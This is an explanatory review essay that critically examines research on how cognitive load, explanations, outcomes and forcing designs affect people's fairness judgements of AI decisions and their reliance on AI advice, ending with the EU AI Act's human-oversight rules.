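The student with the £500 bonus can ask her colleagues what they got, but a loan applicant turned down by an AI system usually doesn't know who else applied, which facts the system used or how it weighed them. An explanation gives him more information but also more to read. If the decision is hard to follow, he could judge it less fair because he can't see the reasons for it, or fairer because he gives up looking for problems.

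Researchers often measure perceived fairness in four parts, which Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, take from legal and organisational psychology:

- Distributive fairness is about the outcome, such as who gets a loan.
- Procedural fairness is about how the lender reached the decision.
- Informational fairness is about whether the applicant received adequate information.
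- Interpersonal fairness is about whether the lender treated him with respect.

All four are perceptions, so a lender that marked down every applicant from one ethnic group could still get high ratings on each of them if nobody found out.

### Explaining a lower rating to a delivery rider

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, used cognitive load theory to predict how 1,107 gig workers would respond to explanations of AI decisions. The workers delivered food for a large platform in China. Yang and colleagues compared factual explanations, which give the reasons for a decision, with counterfactual ones, which say what would have changed it. They also compared local explanations, which are about one decision, with global ones, which are about how the system works in general. These invented examples show how the two distinctions combine:

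| | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Global | "Ratings depend mainly on late deliveries." | "Riders get higher ratings if they deliver on time." |
| Local | "Your rating fell because you delivered four orders late." | "Your rating would not have fallen if you had delivered two of those orders on time." |

Workers were more likely to accept decisions with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and with local explanations than with global ones. But explanations that were both local and counterfactual reduced these benefits. Yang and colleagues think the combination overwhelmed people.

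The abstract of *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, in the Journal of Management Studies, gives acceptance and workers' relations with management as the outcomes and mentions no measure of load, so overload is best treated as the researchers' interpretation. The paper reports that workers who accepted the AI's decisions had better relations with the platform, which included seeing it as fairer. But workers who already thought the platform was fair may have been readier to accept its decisions. *TMI AI* (2026), a Macquarie University press article about the study, goes further and claims that combining the explanations weakened perceptions of fairness.

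A reduced benefit could also mean two different things, as these invented acceptance ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| | Factual and global | Local only | Counterfactual only | Local and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The combination adds little | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| The combination does harm | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

If the two benefits added up, the last column would be 5.0. Both rows are below that, but only the second needs an explanation such as overload. In the first, the two features may give riders much the same help. The press article describes a drop in acceptance, which fits the second row better.

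Even a real drop could have a cause other than overload. A local counterfactual is specific enough to dispute. A rider who reads that two late orders cost him his rating may remember that the restaurant kept him waiting for both, and reject the decision because he understood it. Yang and colleagues found the same effects in a follow-up study with a simpler scenario, which makes the result more reliable. But if overload is the cause, finding the same effects is slightly puzzling, since a simpler scenario should leave people with more working memory for the explanation.

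Acceptance of an AI decision, like acceptance of AI advice, is a poor measure of critical evaluation. In one example, the researchers recommend telling a rider to accept his next two orders within 30 seconds to improve his rating, instead of giving him statistics about his delays. He can read this advice at a red light and act on it, but he can't use it to check whether the platform calculated his rating correctly.

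### Feeling informed

Yurrita and colleagues measured fairness more directly. They showed 267 people a description of a fictional process for approving either holiday loans or home loans. Some descriptions included explanations, some included human oversight, and some gave applicants the right to contest the decision.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness. Neither human oversight nor the loan's purpose (a holiday or a home) had a detectable effect on either rating. But with 267 people split about equally between two groups, the study would often have missed effects smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. People who gave higher ratings for informational and procedural fairness also tended to rate the process as fairer overall.

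Explanations unsurprisingly raised ratings of informational fairness, since people who have received an explanation have more reason to agree that they were well informed, whether or not they could use it to find a mistake. Participants also commented on the conflict between having enough information to understand a decision and having too much to take in. These comments suggest that overload concerns some people, but they can't show that it changed anyone's ratings.

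The right to contest a decision is easier to understand than an explanation of a model, so it may be one of the cues busy people rely on. Yurrita and colleagues point out that an applicant needs to know the reasons for a decision to argue against it. An applicant might therefore rate a process as fairer because it includes an appeal that he lacks the time or information to use. But in an earlier study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs made people see the decisions as fairer.

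In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) had 573 participants judge an AI system that either decided which patients to treat first or predicted which offenders would reoffend. Participants got no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding, unlike the empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. Simple explanations affected trust and understanding more than detailed ones did.

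The type of explanation did not change how fair people thought the systems were. People thought the system that predicted crime was less fair than the one that prioritised patients, regardless of how much they knew about how the systems worked. They may have been judging whether anyone should use AI for that purpose, which does not require knowledge of the system.

Ferguson and colleagues discuss the advantage of simple explanations in terms of information overload, but their summary of the study doesn't mention measuring load. Detail could also lower trust by revealing something worrying. For example, readers who learn from a detailed explanation that a system predicts crime from where people live may trust the system less because they understand it well.

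In one of the online studies in Schöffer's (2023) doctoral thesis, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, people viewed an AI system more favourably when they got more information about it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the information had overloaded them. Yurrita and colleagues, who cite this research, add that explanations raised informational fairness but also made people question parts of the procedure.

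Schöffer warns that dishonest designers could exploit this finding to make vulnerable people trust a problematic system. Cognitive load could make that easier, because people can judge by the amount of information instead of its content. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students who had little at stake agreed more with a proposal after reading nine arguments for it than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak. Likewise, a busy loan applicant who receives a four-page explanation may assume that the lender considered his case carefully, and may rate the decision as fairer than he would if he read all four pages.

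So a long explanation could lower fairness ratings by frustrating people or raise them by impressing people. The two effects could also cancel out, leaving the average rating unchanged. These experiments can't separate the effects, because the researchers varied the explanations but not how busy people were.

The same uncertainty affects the rules for gig work. A 2024 European directive requires platforms to inform workers about automated systems and provide human review of significant decisions. *Beyond the black box*, a LAB University of Applied Sciences blog post about the directive, argues against relying on disclosure. It cites a 2024 study in which too much information made a system feel less fair, and a 2025 study in which workers judged fairness almost entirely by whether their pay seemed proportionate to their effort.

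### When people judge by the result

A loan applicant knows whether he was approved without reading any explanation. If people rely on what is easiest to judge, the outcome should strongly affect how fair an AI decision seems.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read about an algorithm that would supposedly decide who earned a qualification for better-paid work. The description gave the algorithm either similar or very unequal error rates across demographic groups. Each worker then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random.

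Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when it passed them and when its error rates were similar across groups, but passing had the larger effect. It even outweighed the effect of being told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. The researchers checked that participants understood how the algorithm worked, so ignorance is unlikely to explain this. Participants also had no second task, so people can apparently give more weight to their own outcome than to evidence of bias even when they have attention to spare.

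The outcome mattered less to people with more years of education. People who find the description easier to process may rely less on the outcome, but education is also correlated with income, age and many other things. Wang and colleagues also found that describing the development process more openly made people react more strongly to the bias. More information may have helped people take the bias seriously, or just drawn their attention to it.

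People who judge an algorithm's fairness by its outcome may be responding to evidence rather than self-interest. Suppose a worker is sure that she deserves a qualification and thinks there is an even chance that the algorithm deciding her case is fair. A fair algorithm would pass 90 per cent of deserving workers, and an unfair one would pass only 60 per cent. If she passes, the probability that it is fair rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If she fails, it drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. Both conclusions follow from her beliefs, although she may be wrong about deserving to pass.

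Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, compared the effects of outcomes and transparency in an online experiment with 929 people. An AI allocated resources in four scenarios, some of which seemed to need more human judgement than others. People received a good or bad outcome and a low, balanced or high level of transparency. Based on cognitive load theory, the researchers predicted that the balanced level would seem fairest, because low transparency would leave people uninformed and high transparency would overwhelm them.

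The outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the AI. The researchers found evidence that transparency had no main effect, meaning no effect when averaged over all the other conditions. Their Bayesian analysis weighed the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, so this result is stronger than a failure to find an effect.

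Cognitive load theory predicted that a balanced level of transparency would be best. If that had been true across the scenarios, transparency would have had a main effect, so the lack of one counts against the prediction. But it counts against an effect of overload only if people found the most transparent version demanding. The effect of transparency also depended on the type of task, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

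Esch and colleagues also expected transparency to matter more after a bad outcome. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed earlier research on human decisions and found that fair procedures make the most difference to people who get bad outcomes. Loan applicants who are refused have a reason to look for mistakes in the lender's explanation, and load could prevent them from doing so. Successful applicants have little reason to study the explanation even when they aren't busy, so an experiment in which everyone gets a good outcome could miss most of load's effect.

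### Do tired shoppers trust AI more?

*Perceived AI Consumer-Driven Decision Integrity* (Khan and Shehawy, 2025) reports a survey that seems to link cognitive load directly to how people judge AI decisions. In the survey, 828 shoppers in Saudi Arabia who were familiar with AI answered questions about its use in retail. Three questions covered cognitive load and decision fatigue together. The researchers related the answers to "perceived decision integrity", which they describe as the belief that decisions are honest, ethical and consistent.

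Khan and Shehawy report a coefficient of 0.097 between cognitive load and perceived integrity. A person whose reported load is one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate integrity about a tenth of a standard deviation above average. Although people who reported more load thought slightly better of AI decisions, Khan and Shehawy describe load as harmful and recommend reducing it to make people accept AI more.

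The coefficient of 0.097, reported as a direct effect of load on integrity, also seems to be the sum of two indirect effects and not separate evidence that load affects integrity. One indirect effect runs through sensitivity to errors (0.051) and the other through "response bias" (0.046), and they add up to exactly 0.097. The model's other four supposedly direct effects also equal the sums of their indirect routes.

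Both routes are positive, including the one through response bias. In Khan and Shehawy's figures, people who reported more load showed more response bias, and people with more response bias rated integrity higher, even though Khan and Shehawy say response bias damages integrity.

The survey also probably did not measure fairness. The appendices break integrity down into confidence in decisions, intention to buy and trust in the AI system. A shopper could score highly on all three without considering whether the shop treats its customers equally.

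A survey taken at one time can show that people who report more load also report more trust, but not why. At least four explanations would fit:

- Tired shoppers check less, so they notice fewer problems and trust AI more.
- Shoppers who trust AI use it more, and using it tires them.
- Something else raises both, such as a job that involves a lot of AI.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks.

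The last explanation requires only small differences in how readily people agree. Suppose people's real views on load and trust are unrelated and each varies with a standard deviation of one point. If their readiness to agree also shifts their answers to every question, with a standard deviation of a third of a point, the correlation between their answers will be (1/3)² / (1 + (1/3)²), or 0.10. Khan and Shehawy used some reverse-worded questions to limit this problem, and a statistical check found no single factor behind most of the answers, but that check could easily miss an effect this small.

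The first explanation could reconcile the positive coefficient with the claim that load is harmful. If overloaded people trust AI more because they have stopped checking it, their higher ratings are a sign of the harm. Khan and Shehawy suggest something similar when they write that strained shoppers may turn to an AI for reassurance. But then reducing load might lower acceptance instead of raising it. The researchers acknowledge that their survey makes it hard to infer cause and effect.

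### Varying load and fairness together

In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (September 2026), Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues presented an early framework for how people judge the fairness of AI systems. They suggest that people compare a system with their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. An applicant who believes that a lender's system penalises his postcode will probably think it is unfair, even if it never uses postcodes.

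Lindermayr and colleagues expect time pressure, motivation and knowledge of AI to influence how carefully people judge the fairness of AI decisions. They predict that people under time pressure will rely more on simple cues, much as fairness heuristic theory holds that people use first impressions to fill in missing facts. The project is still theoretical, but they plan to test their framework with experiments and surveys.

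The studies described so far cover only parts of this account. Van den Bos and colleagues varied cognitive load but studied decisions made by people, while Yurrita, Esch and their colleagues varied features of AI decisions but not load. Researchers would need to vary both load and the fairness of an AI's procedure in the same experiment. For example, applicants could remember either one digit or seven while reading about a lender that applies its income rule to everyone or only to some people. Researchers could then test whether remembering seven digits shrinks the difference between ratings of the two lenders.

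Such an experiment has to be large. If fairness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 280 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one lender seems half a point fairer than the other. They need about 1,130 for the same chance of detecting that load shrinks this difference by half a point, because they are comparing two differences, each with its own error.

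Researchers should also ask people which rule the lender applied. A person under load might rate an uneven rule as fair because she didn't notice it, or because she noticed it but minded less, as the students in van den Bos and colleagues' study did.

### Seeming fair and being fair

Even an applicant with unlimited time couldn't tell from his own decision letter whether a lending system treats different groups fairly. He would need to see many other applicants' results and choose a standard of fairness.

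Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay it, and in group B, 30 would. In both groups, the system approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't.

| | Would repay | Approved, would repay | Approved, wouldn't repay | Total approved | Share of approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 | 8 | 56 | 86% |
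| Group B | 30 | 24 | 14 | 38 | 63% |

The system is equally accurate across the two groups, both for people who would repay and for people who wouldn't. But it approves fewer people from group B, and those it approves are less likely to repay. Schöffer describes a similar disagreement over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that its scores met other standards of fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, then proved that a system generally can't meet all these standards at once when the groups reoffend at different rates.

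People who help make decisions can change how fair those decisions are, but their impression of the AI may mislead them. In another study in his thesis, Schöffer found that people relied on an AI differently, with opposite effects on fairness, depending on whether its explanations revealed that it used sensitive information such as gender. In a 2024 paper on this research, Schöffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl reported that the explanations didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. People overruled more recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the explanation pointed to words associated with gender, but left more stereotyped mistakes uncorrected when it pointed to words that seemed relevant to the task.

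Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to make people's decisions fairer by warning them about bias in an AI. They had 48 Americans without professional experience decide whether to grant parole to candidates based on real COMPAS records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers.

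To measure bias, Daish and colleagues compared how accurately each participant judged candidates from different groups. The gaps were smallest with the chart. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as they did alone, which could itself make the gaps smaller, because small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who judges four black and four white candidates might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. Daish and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

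The last column of this table gives the average gap expected from unbiased people who get 60 per cent of decisions right, which is about how well the participants did.

| | Decisions per person | Gap by ethnicity | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

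Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as these, and those chance gaps would shrink in the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but the calculation above suggests they could. The accuracy gaps therefore provide little evidence that the chart made anyone's decisions fairer. Comparing the same number of decisions in each condition would be a better test.

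Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent in all three conditions. The share of parole refusals that were correct was 63 per cent with the chart, 53 per cent with the AI alone and 45 per cent without the AI, but this measure may also depend on how many candidates participants refused. Half the candidates had gone on to reoffend, so people who got 60 per cent of all decisions right must have been right in more than half of their refusals overall. The 45 per cent average may therefore partly reflect how the researchers scored participants who refused very few candidates.

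The chart made the tool harder to use. The tool scored 65 out of 100 for usability with the chart, 73 with the AI alone and 76 without the AI. When asked how biased the AI was, participants answered correctly 65 per cent of the time. When asked which group it was biased against, they were correct 60 per cent of the time. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would have given 50 per cent. Usability isn't the same as cognitive load, but these figures suggest that many people had trouble reading the chart.

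Daish and colleagues measured the decisions but did not report how fair they seemed. A parole board that adopted such a chart could truthfully tell candidates that its members see a bias warning with every recommendation. Candidates might then think the process was fairer, even if the members couldn't read the chart and decided as before.

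## What helps people keep evaluating

A bank that wants its loan officer to keep checking an AI's recommendations can try to reduce her cognitive load, so that she has attention left for checking, or make her think more, for example by asking for her own decision before she sees the recommendation. Shorter explanations are an example of the first strategy, and the pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments are examples of the second. The two strategies can conflict, because making her think more also uses up attention, and saving her effort may leave her less involved in the decision.

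Suppose she has 40 files, 8 of them with wrong recommendations, and enough attention to check 20 thoroughly. If a thorough check catches 75 per cent of mistakes and she picks files at random, she catches 3 of the 8 on average. The bank then adds a compulsory question to every file, which takes a quarter as much attention as a thorough check. The 40 questions take as much attention as 10 checks, so she can check only 10 files thoroughly and catches 1.5 mistakes on average. The other 30 files contain about 6 mistakes, and the question has to help her catch a quarter of those just to make up for the lost checks.

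If people have spare attention they aren't using, a question that forces them to think about the AI's advice takes nothing away from their checking, and every mistake it helps them catch is a gain. Most experiments on these forcing measures recruited people with nothing else to do, so they tested the measures under the conditions in which they should work best.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement, while a simulated AI offered suggestions. One design made people wait for the suggestion, another showed it only if they asked, and a third made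 them answer before seeing it.

People who used these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A bank's officers might therefore complain about an effective design or look for ways around it.

People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern in a larger experiment with 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. The students' general willingness to think mattered more than their desire to check its claims on a particular subject. Forcing may therefore give the least help to officers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they need it most.

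The participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study had no second task. A busy officer could answer a message during the wait and then accept the recommendation as quickly as before.

### Asking questions about an AI's plan

Forcing is harder to design when the AI produces a long document instead of a single answer. Many tools now show a plan before they write a draft, so people can catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers planted mistakes in three of the plans, and the drafts based on those plans repeated them.

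One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback, and accepting work that contained a planted mistake counted as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no question. Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the assumptions question most effectively reduced overreliance is therefore based on a comparison with the what-if forcing question, which may have been unhelpful.

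A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even this. In it, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds without any question. But the analysis also ranked all four groups in the opposite order from the raw accuracy figures, and it found that people were more accurate on the tasks with planted mistakes, when the raw figures show they were less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of misjudging the AI's work, which would be much better evidence for it. Checking this would require rerunning the analysis.

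The four groups' reported cognitive load did not differ significantly (p = .39). This is mildly encouraging, but the main tasks involved reading roughly 600 to 1,600 words, so a short question may have added little. The load score also averaged mental demand with time pressure, frustration and other ratings. When people rated the questions themselves, they rated answering both kinds as more mentally demanding than answering only the one about assumptions. They also rated the combination as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly improve their feedback.

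In separate interviews with 12 people, both kinds of question prompted participants to return to parts of the plan and source material they had skipped. That could help an officer who has time to reread a file. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the questions on people with a competing task. They also offered a bonus for good feedback, so even the group without a question had a reason to look carefully.

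### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is perhaps the simplest kind of forcing. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two defendants, but its rating of the third contradicted the evidence.

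Half the participants gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other half did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 66% | 37% |
| Decision was right with the AI's rating on the screen | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 14% | 20% |

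In the first row, only one group had seen the wrong advice, so the large difference shows that wrong advice harms people's judgement. When the people who had judged first then saw the advice, many of them abandoned a correct judgement. The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant, and too few people accepted the wrong rating for a useful comparison in the third.

Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright, and most of the harm seems to have come from making people unsure. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 gave the right rating in the end, 10 accepted the AI's, and 32 chose "medium". An officer with the same doubts might ask for more documents, which is less harmful than a wrong refusal but takes more of her time.

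Agudo and colleagues found much the same in their second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 21 per cent accepted at least one of three wrong ratings, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted significantly more wrong AI predictions when they made their own prediction first. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for participants who predicted first as for those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of accepting wrong advice to 61 per cent.

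These studies conflict less than they seem to. Agudo and colleagues found a clear benefit only in the judgements people made before seeing the advice, while Spillner and colleagues measured final decisions. Neither found that judging first significantly improved decisions made with wrong advice.

Judging first also can't prevent mistakes that people and the AI have in common. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, anyone whose first answer was also wrong had already given the AI's answer. In the group that judged first, 67 per cent of first answers were right, and people switched to the AI's answer in 35 per cent of disagreements. If those averages held when the AI was wrong, then for every 100 wrong predictions, people would make the same mistake on their own 33 times and switch to the AI's answer another 23 times. More than half of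 the measured overreliance would then come from mistakes people made before they saw any advice. The meal questions in Buçinca and colleagues' study had more than two possible answers, so a wrong first answer would match the AI's less often. That may be one reason forcing looked better in that study.

Shared mistakes explain why judging first might not help, but not why it would increase overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people were more open to the AI's advice after putting effort into a decision. Being asked again may also have made people think their first answer needed changing. Or the AI may have confirmed mistakes that people would have reconsidered if they had first seen them as someone else's opinion. All participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result could also depend on something unusual about those four students.

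Neither study gave people another task. The closest test is the study by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues described earlier, in which overreliance rose marginally under time pressure when people answered first. Judging first also takes longer. Spillner and colleagues' participants took an average of 16.4 minutes with the extra step and 13.8 without it, a difference an officer with forty files would notice.

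### Advice on request or after a disagreement

An officer could also ask for advice only when she wants it, which would leave her with less to read. Buçinca and colleagues reported the results for their version of this together with those for their other designs, so they don't show how well it works by itself. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested it separately. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real AI model that judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly.

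In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer on half the pairs and saw it automatically on the rest. They asked on only 27 per cent of the pairs where they could, and their overall accuracy was about the same with or without that choice. They followed the AI's answer more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked because they were unsure, which also made it harder for them to spot a mistake. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed out on its right answers.

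In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but sometimes had to ask if they wanted a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for 13 per cent of these scores, and agreed with the AI less often when they did. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the answer. A request for more information can therefore be followed by either more or less reliance on the AI, depending on what the person asks for.

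The third experiment used disagreement as the trigger. Its 86 participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. For comparison, they also judged some pairs with the AI's answer visible from the start. These figures are per 100 pairs:

| | Advice always visible | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Saw the AI's wrong answer and accepted it | 2.1 | 0.9 |
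| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | 0 | 1.9 |
| Total mistakes | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, though, people rejected correct advice less often when they saw it only after disagreeing with the AI. They also ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often (2.8 pairs compared with 2.1), counting the mistakes they shared with it. The difference in total mistakes was not significant.

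People handled the disagreements fairly well. They switched to the AI's answer in 59 per cent of cases when it was right and 16 per cent when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 1.2, much better than the roughly 0.4 in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Disagreements occurred on only about 15 pairs in 100, and the AI was wrong in more than a third of them, so they were worth checking carefully.

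This arrangement saves an officer from reading most of the recommendations, but she has to decide every file herself. If she is busy and makes her first decisions carelessly, she will have more disagreements to sort out and may make more of the same mistakes as the AI. None of the three experiments tested this by giving people a second task.

### Matching the support to the task

To make checking easier, designers need to know what a person can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) logic questions.

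In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37 per cent of the time on their own, 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 49 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their answers.

In the next two studies, the researchers gave each participant one of several kinds of support and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

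| Support | Visual puzzles solved | Logic questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 53.5–60.5%, with no significant difference between the kinds of support | 48.5% |
| Answer and explanation from a language model | same range | 72.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation from an expert | not tested | 55.5% |

When the AI was wrong, people answered 47.5 per cent of the logic questions correctly if they saw the language model's explanations, compared with 27.5 per cent if they saw only its answer. With the explanations, they also agreed with more of its right answers, so the explanations hadn't just made them more trusting or more suspicious. On the puzzles, people who saw such explanations corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's mistakes.

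A likely reason is that people can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route helped but written directions didn't. But Cohen and colleagues also used different language models for the two tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the quality of the explanations may have differed too. Each group had only 20 people.

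The researchers also calculated what would have happened on the puzzles if the AI had decided whenever it strongly preferred one option, leaving people to decide the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when the same people decided everything. A busy officer would have fewer files to review under this arrangement, but nobody would check the AI's confident mistakes. The calculation also reused answers from people who had time for every puzzle, and Cohen and colleagues didn't vary load in any of the studies.

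### Handing over part of the work

Handing some of the steps to the AI is the most direct way to lower cognitive load, but it can make people worse at judging their own performance. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people without support. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

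Suppose the loan officer gets 75 files in 100 right. If she feels 90 per cent sure on average, she may not recheck files that need it. If she feels only 60 per cent sure, she may abandon correct decisions when the AI disagrees. Cheatle and Banks describe underconfidence as a known cause of automation bias. Taking more work off her could therefore increase overreliance, even though it frees up her attention.

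This finding is about confidence, however, and doesn't show that people accepted more wrong advice. Some underconfidence may also be reasonable, because people who have handed over most of a decision have less evidence about whether it is right, and may doubt the system more than themselves. The experiment varied how much support people had, not how busy they were with other work.

### What European law asks of overseers

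Article 14 of the European AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations for human decisions. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, so this would cover the loan officer.

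These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee.

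Being aware of automation bias or an AI's mistakes isn't always enough to keep people evaluating. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants in a flight simulation about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. These participants followed wrong instructions from the automation less often than untrained participants, but missed just as many problems that it failed to report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review mentioned earlier, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants kept using an AI's answers after noticing its mistakes.

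More specific information may work better, as the warning about unusual rooms did in the apartment experiments. Experiencing failures can help too. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants see an aid fail during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still didn't check everything they needed to.

Agudo and colleagues recommend telling overseers how often a system is wrong. They give the example of RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the people it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 per cent also includes decisions about the many prisoners it classifies as lower-risk, so the two figures don't show how often officials should have overruled it. Officials don't see the 18 per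 cent figure when they use the system, and a general warning about automation bias wouldn't help them identify which ratings to doubt.

Participants in Skitka's and Bahner's experiments worked in simulations of demanding jobs, but neither experiment compared the effect of training on busier and less busy people. An officer who has learned about automation bias might forget it when she is busy, or remember it but have no time to open the bank statements.
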